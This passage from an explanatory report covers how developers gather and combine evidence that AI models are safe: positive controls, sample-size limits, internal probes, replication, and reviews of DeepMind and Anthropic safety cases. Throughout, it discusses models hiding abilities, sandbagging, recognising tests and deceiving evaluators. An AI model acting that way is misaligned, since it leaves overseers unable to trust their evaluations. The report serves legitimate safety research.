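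This is far fewer than 30,000 trials, but the developer has to know the success rate is 90%. Kaur says measuring that rate requires a positive control, a reference model that definitely has the ability. Developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them. The measured rate will be too high if the model under test hides its ability better than the reference model does. Four teams that use the same technique might also all fail for the same reason.

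Researchers can measure how often a detector works by testing it on models built with a known flaw. But if a detector flags all ten models in such a test, it could still miss up to 26% of models with the same kind of flaw, at 95% confidence. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, researchers would need to test 299 such models with no misses. The result would still apply only to flaws that resemble the built-in ones, and lie detectors have often failed on unfamiliar lies.

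**Internal measurements.** When a probe finds no problem in a model's internals, that result is stronger evidence if the probe has usually been right about models with known flaws, or in other cases where the answer is known. Running the same probe again adds little, because it would probably miss the same problems both times.

**Knowing how a model was trained** helps to estimate p before any test, and the model cannot change this evidence by behaving well while someone watches. For example, a developer that knows its training never rewarded concealment has less reason to expect it. But experience with earlier models is weak evidence about rare faults. If 20 models from similar training all turned out to be safe, the share of models from such training that are unsafe could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Developers' records may also be wrong. Anthropic found errors in its own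 training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Claude Mythos Preview. It judged them unlikely to pose a significant safety risk at that level of ability, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

If outsiders replicate a test result, the developer is less likely to have made a mistake or reported selectively. Replication doesn't help if every tester's work has the same weakness, such as using a test the model can recognise. A review of the developer's written argument is weaker evidence than replication, because the reviewers may have to take the underlying results on trust.

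### Safety cases

Developers and regulators have begun to combine such evidence in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some premises concern the model itself, and others concern its surroundings or how harm comes about. The table separates these premises for two examples.

| Safety case | Premises about the model | Other premises |
|---|---|---|
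| Google DeepMind on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | It lacks either top human-level stealth or enough awareness of its own situation | A misaligned AI would need both to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops people who are less stealthy |
| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | It has no dangerous, coherent goals, and it cannot deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence | Internal monitoring and security controls reduce the risk |

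Google DeepMind's argument requires only that the model lack one of the two abilities. If there was a 10% chance that it had each ability and the two were independent, the chance that it had both would be 1%. But that chance would be 10% if a model with one always had the other, or if a model that hid one also hid the other.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months examining this argument for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not reliably show top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim the safety case needs, that Gemini lacked such stealth in real use. Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, and some of the tests were less independent than their number suggested.

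The reviewers also questioned the premise that severe harm requires stealth. In 2012, a faulty code release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither accident involved stealth, so even perfect evidence about Gemini's abilities would not have completed the argument.

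Anthropic's premise that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous goals depends on its other premise, that the model cannot deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. If the second premise were false, Anthropic would lose much of its reason to believe the first. More behavioural tests of the model's goals could not make up for doubt about its ability to deceive. Evidence from outside the model's control, such as training records, would help more.

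Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, includes both kinds of evidence. One part covers the training data, the training environments and how the company monitored training. Another covers abilities that could undermine oversight, such as keeping secrets and reasoning without writing it out. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

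METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these arguments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which drew on an unredacted version of the report on Opus 4.6, found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly but would have benefited from more analysis in places. According to METR (2025), Anthropic argued in an earlier report on Opus 4 and 4.1 that its conclusion also applied to future models within a stated scope. Such a claim needs evidence that the future models will share the relevant properties.

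Outside review is not yet routine. Zvi (2026) says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that can request a review of Anthropic's August 2026 report had not done so.

### Whether anyone can put numbers on this

Many of the probabilities in such an argument are little more than guesses. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues left point estimates out of their main findings because the estimates would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would hold in real use, which a formula for combining probabilities could not resolve.

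Combining many estimates makes the problem worse. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied part of an argument that a model could not help cyberattackers. This part required seven components to hold. If the components were independent, a developer had to be 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in all seven. Barrett, Fox and colleagues doubted that anyone could reach such confidence, especially about future events. To bring the chance of an error below 1 in 10,000, a developer's average doubt about each component would have to be less than about 1 in 70,000.

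They still recommend making the estimates, because doing so shows which doubts matter most and leads to better arguments. They also suggest supporting a claim with several different arguments, so that it still holds if one fails. To make estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models act as a panel of experts. But if the models share a bias, they will reproduce that too.

Anyone who decides to rely on a property also makes a judgement about p, even if they do not write it down. Stating that judgement in words can hide large differences in probability. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had described alignment risk as "low" where the main text said "very low". An overseer cannot tell from either phrase whether the risk is below 1 in 100 or below 1 in 10,000.

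The overseer often doesn't need a precise figure for p. If the threshold is 1/3, estimates of 2% and 10% lead to the same decision. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, an overseer with only rough estimates usually should not rely on the property. Suppose it considers p equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 200, almost all of it from the higher figure. To meet the threshold, the overseer would have to be about 99% sure that the higher figure was wrong.

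When a developer can't be that sure, reducing the loss may be easier than proving that p is small. If the developer in the code example released each change gradually, so that a harmful one cost $1,000 instead of $100,000, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 100, and the developer would need about 300 clean trials instead of 30,000.
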